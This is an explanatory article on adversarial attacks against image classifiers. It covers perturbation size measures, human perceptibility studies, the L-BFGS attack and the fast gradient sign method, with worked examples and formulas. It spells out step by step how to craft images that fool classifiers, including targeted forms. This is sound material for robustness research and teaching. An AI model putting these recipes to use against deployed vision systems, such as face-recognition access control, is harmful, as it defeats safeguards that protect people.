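# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers: FGSM, JSMA and adversarial generation as optimisation

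## Image classifiers, input gradients and measures of change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the weights can usually alter a picture so slightly that a person still sees a panda while the network outputs "gibbon". The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

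According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's research groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial images in 2013. Both groups used the classifier's gradients to choose the changes. Other methods soon followed, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel slightly in one step, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels. Both methods use the derivative of a classifier's output with respect to a pixel, and both need a way to measure the size of a change.

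### From pixels to a label

A network receives a greyscale image as a list $x$ of numbers, one per pixel. The number $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

Most experiments use images from three public datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes, so $x$ has 784 entries. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, so $x$ has 3,072 entries. ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The network Inception v3 takes them at 299×299 pixels, so $x$ has 268,203 entries.

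The classifier turns $x$ into one score per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)$ for these scores, the logits, and $F(x)$ for the probabilities that the network's last step makes out of them. That last step is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$F(x)_j = \frac{e^{Z(x)_j}}{\sum_k e^{Z(x)_k}}$$

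The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1 (these add up to 3.5), so the softmax converts them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1.

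| | Cat | Chicken | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| $e$ to the power of the logit | 2.72 | 9.03 | 1.35 |
| Probability | 0.208 | 0.689 | 0.103 |
| Cross-entropy if this is the given label | 1.572 | 0.372 | 2.272 |

The last row holds the loss, a number that tells how badly the output fits a given label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of that label:

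$$L(x, y) = -\ln F(x)_y$$

If the picture does show a chicken, the loss is $-\ln 0.689 = 0.372$. A network that gave "chicken" a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

If a change to the picture raises the cat logit from 1.0 to 2.3 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of "cat" becomes 0.490 and that of "chicken" 0.444, so the label flips. The loss for "chicken" rises from 0.372 to 0.813. The label changes only when the cat logit passes 2.2. Everywhere else its derivative is zero, so it doesn't show which changes to the picture would bring the label closer to flipping. Attackers differentiate the loss instead because it changes smoothly throughout.

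### Gradients for weights and gradients for pixels

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, written $\theta$. For each weight, the training program computes the derivative of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight moved, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives at once by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting at the loss and going back through the network one layer at a time.

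An attack uses gradients as training does, but to change the image instead of the parameters $\theta$. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe training as a search over $\theta$ for a low loss on fixed images, and an attack as a search over the image for a high loss with $\theta$ fixed. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, likewise describe the early attacks as using gradients to update the input instead of the network. This takes almost no extra computation, because backpropagation already computes derivatives back to the first layer, and one more application of the chain rule gives the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

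The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, which contains one derivative per pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. The size of the entry is the rate at which the loss changes. Like any derivative, it describes only small changes, because the rate may be different further from $x$.

The input gradient contains the derivatives of a single loss with respect to every pixel, while the Jacobian contains the derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel. Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the "forward derivative". For an MNIST classifier, the input gradient has 784 entries and the Jacobian has 10 × 784 = 7,840. For an ImageNet classifier with 299×299 inputs, the Jacobian has about 268 million entries, and computing it with ordinary backpropagation takes a separate backward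 pass for each of the 1,000 classes.

When the outputs in the table are the logits, the chain rule ties the two together:

$$\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \left(F(x)_j - 1_{j=y}\right)\frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The symbol $1_{j=y}$ is 1 when class $j$ is the given label and 0 otherwise, so each class's derivative is weighted by the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the given label. For the chicken picture, the weights are 0.208 for cat, −0.311 for chicken and 0.103 for dog. If brightening a pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 2, lowers the chicken logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the dog logit unchanged, the pixel's entry in the input gradient is 0.208 × 2 + 0.311 × 1 ≈ 0.73. Brightening it by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.007, and recomputing the softmax with the new logits gives the same figure.

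The weighted sum loses information about which logits a pixel affects. A pixel that only raises the cat logit, at a rate of 1, gets an entry of 0.208 in the input gradient, and a pixel that only raises the dog logit, at a rate of 2, gets 0.206. These entries are almost equal, although the first pixel pushes the picture towards "cat" and the second towards "dog". An attacker who wants "dog" in particular can instead differentiate the loss for the label "dog" or, as JSMA does, use the Jacobian, which keeps the classes separate.

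### What the attacker wants and knows

The term "adversarial example" has no settled definition. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an input that someone designed to cause a mistake and that still resembles a valid input to a human. Goodfellow, who coined the term, uses a broader definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), counting any input that an attacker intends the model to get wrong, even if it didn't begin as a clean image or the attack fails. One of his examples is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag.

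The narrower sense of "adversarial example" is the useful one for gradient attacks on images. It means an input changed on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it while a person would still give it the original label. The attacked image is $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. This sense excludes Goodfellow's apple. It also excludes the "fooling images" that Papernot and colleagues mention, such as a field of noise that a network labels a television with high confidence, because noise has no original label to keep.

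A threat model states an attacker's goal and resources. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims for a particular one. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a door with face recognition needs a targeted attack, because the door opens only if the system mistakes the intruder for someone with access. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, so their success rates mean little unless we know how the target was chosen. Carlini and Wagner report three figures for each of their attacks, for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

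In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the network's gradients. NIST's broad definition also includes knowledge of the training data, but Papernot and colleagues point out that the architecture and weights are enough, and FGSM and JSMA need nothing more. Few real attackers know even that much. NIST studies white-box attacks anyway because they test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner add the practical reason that an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute on its answers, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original.

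### Three measures of size

If an attacker could change the image without limit, the problem would be trivial, since replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon would do. Attacks therefore come with a measure of how big $\delta$ is. Three are in common use:

- The L0 size is the number of pixels that changed, by whatever amount.
- The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
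- The L∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

Adding the perturbation $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0, 0)$ to an image of four grey pixels changes two of them, so the perturbation's L0 size is 2. Its L2 size is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and its L∞ size is 0.4.

Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the measure. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has a size of 1 in L0, L2 and L∞. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L0 size of 784 and an L2 size of 2.8, but an L∞ size of only 0.1. FGSM works under an L∞ limit, which allows small changes to every pixel, while JSMA works under an L0 limit, which allows changes of any size to a few pixels.

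Papers count L0 differently for colour images, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changed. Other work counts each changed colour value, which can make the L0 figure for the same perturbation up to three times as large.

An attack's budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change it allows. Papers state it for pixel values that run either from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, the whole numbers in which image files usually store brightness. Work on MNIST tends to use the first scale and work on ImageNet the second. Dividing by 255 converts the second scale to the first, so an $\varepsilon$ of 8 in an ImageNet paper is about 0.03, much smaller than an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 in an MNIST paper.

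| L∞ budget, 0 to 255 | Same budget, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.0157 |
| 8 | 0.0314 |
| 16 | 0.0627 |
| 25.5 | 0.1 |
| 76.5 | 0.3 |

Many papers avoid the confusion by writing the fraction itself, as in 8/255. L2 sizes convert in the same way, but L0 sizes are counts, so they do not change.

### What people notice

There is only poor evidence that a perturbation with a small L∞ or L2 norm is imperceptible, although papers often call it "imperceptible" on that basis. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 measured perturbation size with a p-norm, half of those because earlier papers had. They then ran an experiment in which participants, 42 of whom passed an attention check, looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation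 step by step until they could just see a difference.

L∞ does not match perception, because participants noticed different kinds of change at different L∞ sizes. In the cat photograph, they noticed a change to a 101×101 square at a median of 12 (out of 255), but a change to a rectangle of 8×12 pixels only at 35. L0 and L2 failed similar tests. Sen and colleagues also altered 288 red values by equal amounts, either scattered over the picture or around the cat's eyes. At equal strength the two perturbations have the same L0, L2 and L∞ size, yet participants noticed the scattered one at a median strength of 62 and the one around the eyes at 37. None of these measures takes account of where a pixel is, and people look at eyes. Three photographs is a small sample, and the participants could always go back to the original, which a person inspecting images in practice might not have, but one clear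 mismatch is enough to refute the claim that a single number determines what people see.

The measures can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation of a picture is nearly invisible but changes many pixel values.

There is some rough guidance on budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that volunteers viewing photographs of faces did no better than chance at spotting changes within 4/255, and were right about 61% of the time at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) likewise describes changes within 8/255 as small and, in a minority of images, visible on close inspection. The pattern of the change also matters. For *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via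 Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants saw forty images, ten from each of four attacks with the same budget of 16/255, and picked the twenty that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others. Because everyone had to choose exactly half, these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people detect them.

Goodfellow thinks the purpose of a budget is to keep an image's label the same, rather than to make the change invisible. Nobody can pay people to label every image that an attack produces, so researchers assume that an image close enough to a labelled one has the same label, and they need a distance for which that holds. L2 is a poor choice for MNIST by this test. Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 was 4.8 from a copy with random noise added, which was still plainly a 4. L∞ gave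 the right order, with the noisy copy 0.3 from the original and the closest pair of different digits he found 0.76 apart (he left out the 1s, because many of them look like 7s). People can easily see noise of size 0.3, but they still read the same digit, which is all that the definition of an adversarial example requires.

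## Misclassification as an optimisation problem

An attacker has to balance the size of a change to an image against its effect on the classifier. The two standard approaches are to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label, or to set a maximum size and find the change within that limit that most increases the classifier's error.

### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

In Carlini and Wagner's notation, the smallest-perturbation problem for a target label $t$ is

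$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

An untargeted attack replaces the condition on the label with $C(x+\delta) \neq y$. The box constraint keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, because otherwise $x+\delta$ might not be a valid image.

The budget problem is

$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

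Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat most earlier attacks as attempts to solve this problem.

The budget problem uses the loss as an imperfect proxy for the predicted label. Suppose a network gives a picture of a chicken probabilities of 0.45 for chicken, 0.275 for cat and 0.275 for dog, so the predicted label is correct. If the probabilities are instead 0.45 for chicken, 0.50 for cat and 0.05 for dog, the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.80 in both cases. With three classes, a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct label, because chicken has more than half of the probability, and a loss above $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ guarantees a wrong one, because chicken has less than a third. Between these values, the label can be either correct or wrong, so an attacker who has solved the budget problem still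 has to run the classifier on the result to check the label.

The two problems are closely related. If the smallest perturbation that flips an image's label has size 0.03, some attack succeeds with a budget of 0.04 and none succeeds with 0.02. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when attacked within a given budget. If the smallest perturbation is known for every image, robust accuracy at any budget can be found by counting the images whose smallest perturbation exceeds the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) base their evaluation method on this count. They plot it against the budget $\varepsilon$ and call the result the robustness–perturbation curve.

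There is no formula for the smallest perturbation, so researchers have to estimate it with attacks. A successful attack proves that a perturbation of a certain size is enough, but a smaller one may exist. The estimated robustness curve can therefore lie above the true one, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Attacks built for a fixed perturbation budget can also be used to estimate the smallest perturbation. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, does this by searching for the smallest budget at which each one succeeds.

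Which problem to solve depends on the purpose. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Minimal changes show how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who can change an image by up to $\varepsilon$ does better to use that freedom to make the classifier confident in the wrong label. This is a good argument for testing with a budget, but not with only one, because the ranking of defences can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

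### Turning the label into a penalty

Gradient methods need a slope to follow, and the constraint $C(x+\delta) = t$ has none, because the label's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

The problem is also hard to solve because it is not convex. A minimisation problem is convex if its objective never curves downwards and a straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the allowed region. Going downhill in a convex problem leads to the best answer, because there are no worse local minima to get stuck in. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, point out that the untargeted problem is not convex even for a linear classifier. The images that a linear classifier labels "chicken" form a convex region, and the attacker has to find an image outside it. An image on one side may be labelled "cat" and an image on the opposite side "dog", while the image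 halfway between them is labelled "chicken", so the region of allowed images is not convex.

For a linear classifier, choosing a target label makes the problem convex, because the region of images assigned to any single label, such as "dog", is convex. An attacker could solve the problem once for each wrong label and keep the adversarial image closest to the original. On ImageNet that means solving 999 problems per image, which Tabacof and Valle considered too much computation, so they drew target labels at random. The problem is harder for a deep network, because the region for a single label can have a complicated shape and the loss that the attacker maximises within a fixed perturbation budget can have many local maxima.

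The usual remedy for the missing slope is a penalty. The attacker drops the constraint on the label and adds the loss for the target label to the objective:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \, L(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Both terms now have gradients. The first pulls the image back towards the original, the second pulls it towards the target, and the constant $c$ sets their relative strength.

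A toy case shows what $c$ does. Take a classifier with two classes and an image in which only one pixel, a black one, may change. Let the target's logit exceed the other logit by $10(\delta - 0.3)$, so that the label flips once the pixel has brightened by 0.3. The cross-entropy for the target is then $\ln(1 + e^{-10(\delta - 0.3)})$, and minimising the penalised objective gives:

| $c$ | Best $\delta$ | Result |
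|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | Label unchanged |
| 0.12 | 0.30 | On the boundary |
| 1 | 0.52 | Target label, with a needlessly large change |

The best choice is the smallest $c$ that causes misclassification. A smaller value leaves the label unchanged, while a larger one changes the image more than necessary, because the cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has flipped. Carlini and Wagner call the penalised and constrained problems equivalent because, for some $c$, they have the same optimal solution.

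That assumes the solver finds the best solution, which it may not do on a real network. Carlini and Wagner tested how much the choice of $c$ matters on MNIST, using their own loss in place of the cross-entropy. With $c$ below 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. When they took the smallest $c$ that worked, in 70% of cases the perturbation was within 5% of the best they could get with any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%.

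*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes a more elaborate penalty method for finding one perturbation that works on a whole set of inputs while respecting extra constraints. The method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which gives each constraint a squared penalty plus a linear term with an adjustable coefficient. With a squared penalty alone, the weight may have to grow to infinity to enforce a constraint exactly, and the linear term removes that need.

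### From spam filters to gradients

The idea of evading a classifier with small changes is older than its use on deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace it to work on spam filters that began in 2004. A linear spam filter gives every word a weight, so a spammer can get a readable message through by altering a few of the words with the largest weights.

A nonlinear classifier's gradient shows which features matter at any particular input, the same information that a linear classifier's weights provide. Some researchers had hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and they suspected that the nonlinearity itself was the protection. Biggio and Roli attribute the result to the strategy, which suited linear classifiers, and say that nobody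 had yet tried one designed for a nonlinear target.

Šrndić and Laskov then joined Biggio, Corona and others to test this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a paper that dates from 2013. They solve a version of the budget problem for two-class classifiers that compute a positive score for malicious inputs and a negative score for legitimate ones. The attacker minimises the score while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They decided against stopping just past zero, because the defender could undo such an attack by moving the threshold slightly.

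The algorithm is plain gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the score, takes a step of fixed length in the opposite direction, and moves the result back to the edge of the allowed region if the step went outside it. It repeats this until the score stops improving.

They first tried the attack on handwritten digits, against a linear classifier trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels in total, and the limit for all steps together was 5,000, an average of about 6.4 out of 255 per pixel. The classifier labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although the image only weakly resembled one.

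The main experiment was on PDF malware, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that rewarded similarity to known legitimate files. This gave the search a usable gradient, and many more attacks succeeded. Researchers later used the term gradient masking for cases like this, where unhelpful gradients hide a network's vulnerability.

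### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to use gradients for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the object's structure to change, but the resulting images looked the same as the originals.

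They posed the smallest-perturbation problem with a target label and the L2 size, and replaced the label constraint with a penalty. The attack goes as follows:

1. Choose a correctly labelled image, a wrong label $t$ and a value of $c$.
2. Minimise the penalised objective with the algorithm L-BFGS, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
3. Run the classifier on the result. If the label is $t$, try a smaller $c$, and if not, try a larger one.
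4. Repeat until the smallest working $c$ is known closely enough, and keep the perturbation it gave.

L-BFGS (limited-memory BFGS) performs the minimisation. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, but L-BFGS also compares the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which helps it choose the direction and length of the next step. The full table of second derivatives for a 784-pixel image would have 614,656 entries, and L-BFGS avoids storing it by keeping information from only some recent steps. Szegedy and colleagues used a version that handles the box constraint directly.

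The original paper gives little detail about the search over $c$, and its formula is confusing. It multiplies the size of the perturbation by $c$, then uses the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. A small $c$ in that position penalises large perturbations only lightly, so choosing the smallest $c$ makes sense only if $c$ multiplies the loss instead.

Tabacof and Valle place it there and describe the full search. They start with a tiny $c$ and double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed. In the toy case above, they would start at 0.01, then try 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, which fail, and 0.16, which works. Halving the interval would then bring them close to 0.12. They save time by starting each run of L-BFGS from the best perturbation so far. Their largest problem had 146,523 unknowns, one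 for each colour value in the image. Some networks have hundreds of millions of weights, and the much smaller number of unknowns here makes an algorithm like L-BFGS practical.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network they studied and every image they tried. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2 / n}$. For an MNIST image, multiplying the distortion by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ gives the L2 size. For six MNIST models, they report the average distortion that brought accuracy on the training images down to 0%:

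| Model | Error on clean test images | Average distortion | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with a softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

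Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps weights small, and an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. The linear model with extreme weight decay is the most resistant, but it also misclassifies a fifth of the clean test images. The changes that fool it have an L2 length of 3.9, which may not be small. Goodfellow's images of a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart in L2 distance, so a change of 3.9 could in principle turn one digit into another. The changes for the two networks with hidden layers are shorter, at 1.6 and 1.8, so we can be more confident that the digit has stayed the same.

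Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes, even when it is much stronger, which shows how much the direction of a change matters. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial changes, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network with hidden layers, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%, while optimised changes of about 0.06 caused an error rate of 100%.

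The changes were smaller still on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and made it label various pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. Many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others.

All these distances are upper bounds, since L-BFGS can stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a rerun of the attack on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The mean distortion over 900 examples was 0.089, compared with 0.065 in the original study. A different training run or choice of targets could explain the gap just as easily as a worse search. On VGG16, another ImageNet network, the mean over 112 examples was 0.0107. The exact distortions depend on the set-up,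 but they are small in both studies.

### Replacing the loss with its slope

The L-BFGS attack is slow. Tabacof and Valle allow 150 iterations for each value of $c$, and every iteration needs at least one gradient, so trying ten values can take 1,500 gradients or more for a single image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that needing this much computation had made it impractical to train networks on adversarial examples.

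The budget problem offers a shortcut. Write $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$ for the input gradient at the original image. For small changes,

$$L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker cannot change $L(x, y)$, so the task is to make $g \cdot \delta$ as large as possible within the budget. Solving this linearised problem requires one gradient and no search. The best $\delta$ depends on how the attacker measures its size.

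**L∞.** Each pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. Pixel $i$ contributes $g_i \delta_i$, which is largest when the pixel moves the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign. Hence

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

The sum of absolute values, $\|g\|_1$, is the L1 norm of the gradient. This perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived this way. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that it requires a single pass of backpropagation. The solution is approximate for a deep network but exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, because the logistic loss always rises when the linear score moves against the correct label.

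**L2.** The product $g \cdot \delta$ equals $\|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2 \cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. The cosine is at most 1, which happens when $\delta$ points along $g$. So

$$\delta = \varepsilon \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \|g\|_2$$

Pixels now move in proportion to their gradients instead of all moving equally. The cosine also helps explain why noise has so little effect. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. The cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about $1/28$, and the random direction is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

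**L0.** If the attacker may change only $k$ pixels but can change them freely, each chosen pixel should go all the way to black or white. A pixel with a positive gradient has room $1 - x_i$ to brighten, and one with a negative gradient has room $x_i$ to darken. Changing it therefore gains

$$|g_i| \times \text{room}_i$$

and the best choice is the $k$ pixels for which this product is largest. This is the idea behind sparse attacks such as JSMA, which change a few pixels by a lot.

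A limit on the total amount of change, the L1 size $\sum_i |\delta_i|$, also leads to sparse perturbations. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, give the solution, which is to push the pixel with the largest gradient as far as it can go, then the next largest, until the total change reaches the L1 limit. Biggio and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their PDF attacks on linear classifiers, where the attack added the keyword with the largest weight until it reached the maximum count, then went on to the next. Under an L1 limit, the gradient alone determines the order in which pixels are changed. The order can differ under an L0 limit, which counts each changed pixel once however far it moves, so how far each pixel can move also matters.

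One formula covers L∞, L2 and L1 if the box constraint is ignored. A lemma in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the best perturbation under any Lp norm. Scaled to a budget of $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i) \frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{q-1}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

For L∞, $q$ is 1, so the exponent is 0 and every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount. For L2, $q$ is 2 and the changes are proportional to the gradient. As $p$ falls towards 1, $q$ goes to infinity and the perturbation concentrates entirely on the pixels with the largest gradient magnitude.

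### A four-pixel example

Take an image of four pixels, $x = (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5)$, with input gradient $g = (0.5, -2, 0.1, 1)$. The second pixel is white, and darkening it raises the loss faster than any other change. The predicted gains are:

| Limit | Best perturbation | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ size of 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.36 |
| L2 size of 0.2 | (0.044, −0.174, 0.009, 0.087) | 0.46 |
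| L1 size of 0.4 | (0, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| One pixel, changed freely | (0, −1, 0, 0) | 2 |

Under the L∞ limit the gain is $0.1 \times (0.5 + 2 + 0.1 + 1) = 0.36$. The third pixel moves as far as the second but contributes only 0.01 to the gain, compared with 0.2 for the second. The L2 norm of the gradient is $\sqrt{0.25 + 4 + 0.01 + 1} \approx 2.29$, so the gain under the L2 limit is $0.2 \times 2.29 \approx 0.46$.

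For the one-pixel attack, the products of gradient and room are 0.25, 2, 0.05 and 0.5, so the attack changes the second pixel. If it could change two pixels, it would also change the fourth, for a total of 2.5. If the second pixel had started at 0.2 instead of 1, it would have had so little room to darken that its product would have been only 0.4, and the fourth pixel would have been the better choice despite having half the gradient.

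The gains rise from the L∞ limit to L2 to L1 because of how the budgets are matched, whatever the classifier. The L∞ perturbation has an L2 size of exactly 0.2 and an L1 size of exactly 0.4, so it is also allowed under the other two limits, and the best perturbation under either of those limits gains at least as much. Huang and colleagues matched their budgets in this way when they attacked networks that play Atari games, and found that the L1 attack did the most damage, a ranking that follows from the budgets when the loss is linear.

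The box constraint can rule out these solutions. If the second pixel's gradient were +2, the attack would need to brighten a pixel that is already white, so the L∞ gain would drop from 0.36 to 0.16. Clipping the pixel at 1 would still give the best L∞ perturbation, because each pixel has its own limit. Under L2, the pixels share one limit, so clipping alone would leave part of the allowed perturbation length unused.

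The predicted gain of 2 is also the least reliable figure in the table, because turning a white pixel black is the largest change a pixel can undergo.

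## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient per image and uses it to find the perturbation that most increases a linear approximation of the loss within an L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 and argued that it works because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. Researchers still use the attack but disagree about this explanation.

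### The algorithm

The attacker has an image $x$, its label $y$, the network's weights and a budget $\varepsilon$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network forward on $x$ and compute the loss $L(x, y)$.
2. Run backpropagation from the loss back to the pixels, which gives the input gradient.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign: +1, −1, or 0 if the entry is exactly zero.
4. Multiply the signs by $\varepsilon$ and add them to the image.
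5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

In one line, this is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))\right)$$

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) sometimes call the method's output a "candidate adversarial image", because the attacker still has to check its label.

The original formula has no clipping step. On MNIST, nearly every pixel is close to pure black or pure white, so clipping cancels many of the changes to pixel values and makes the attack weaker than an unclipped one with the same $\varepsilon$.

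### Targeted and L2 forms

To aim for a particular label $t$, the attacker computes the loss for $t$ instead of $y$. The step now has a minus sign, because the attacker wants this loss to fall:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t))\right)$$

In the earlier chicken picture, one pixel raised only the cat logit, at a rate of 1, and another raised only the dog logit, at a rate of 2. Brightening either pixel raises the loss for "chicken", so the untargeted attack brightens both. If the target is "dog", the gradient of the loss for "dog" is 0.208 at the cat pixel and (0.103 − 1) × 2 ≈ −1.79 at the dog pixel. The targeted attack lowers this loss, so it darkens the cat pixel and brightens the dog pixel.

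Kurakin and colleagues often choose as the target the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, $t = \arg\min_j F(x)_j$, which for the chicken picture is "dog". If this attack succeeds, the mistake is usually drastic. A random target also works, but Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, note that it may only make the network confuse two breeds of dog.

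The least-likely-class form also has the advantage of not using the true label. A network trained on FGSM images can learn to recognise the true label from the perturbation itself, so Kurakin and colleagues advise against using that label to generate test attacks. An untargeted attack can use the network's prediction instead.

The L2 form replaces the signs of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, which is the step derived earlier for an L2 budget. Akhtar and Mian credit it to Miyato and colleagues. Its $\varepsilon$ is an L2 length, so its values are not comparable with FGSM's. On a 299×299 colour image, an FGSM perturbation with an L∞ budget of 0.03 has an L2 length of about 15.5 before clipping.

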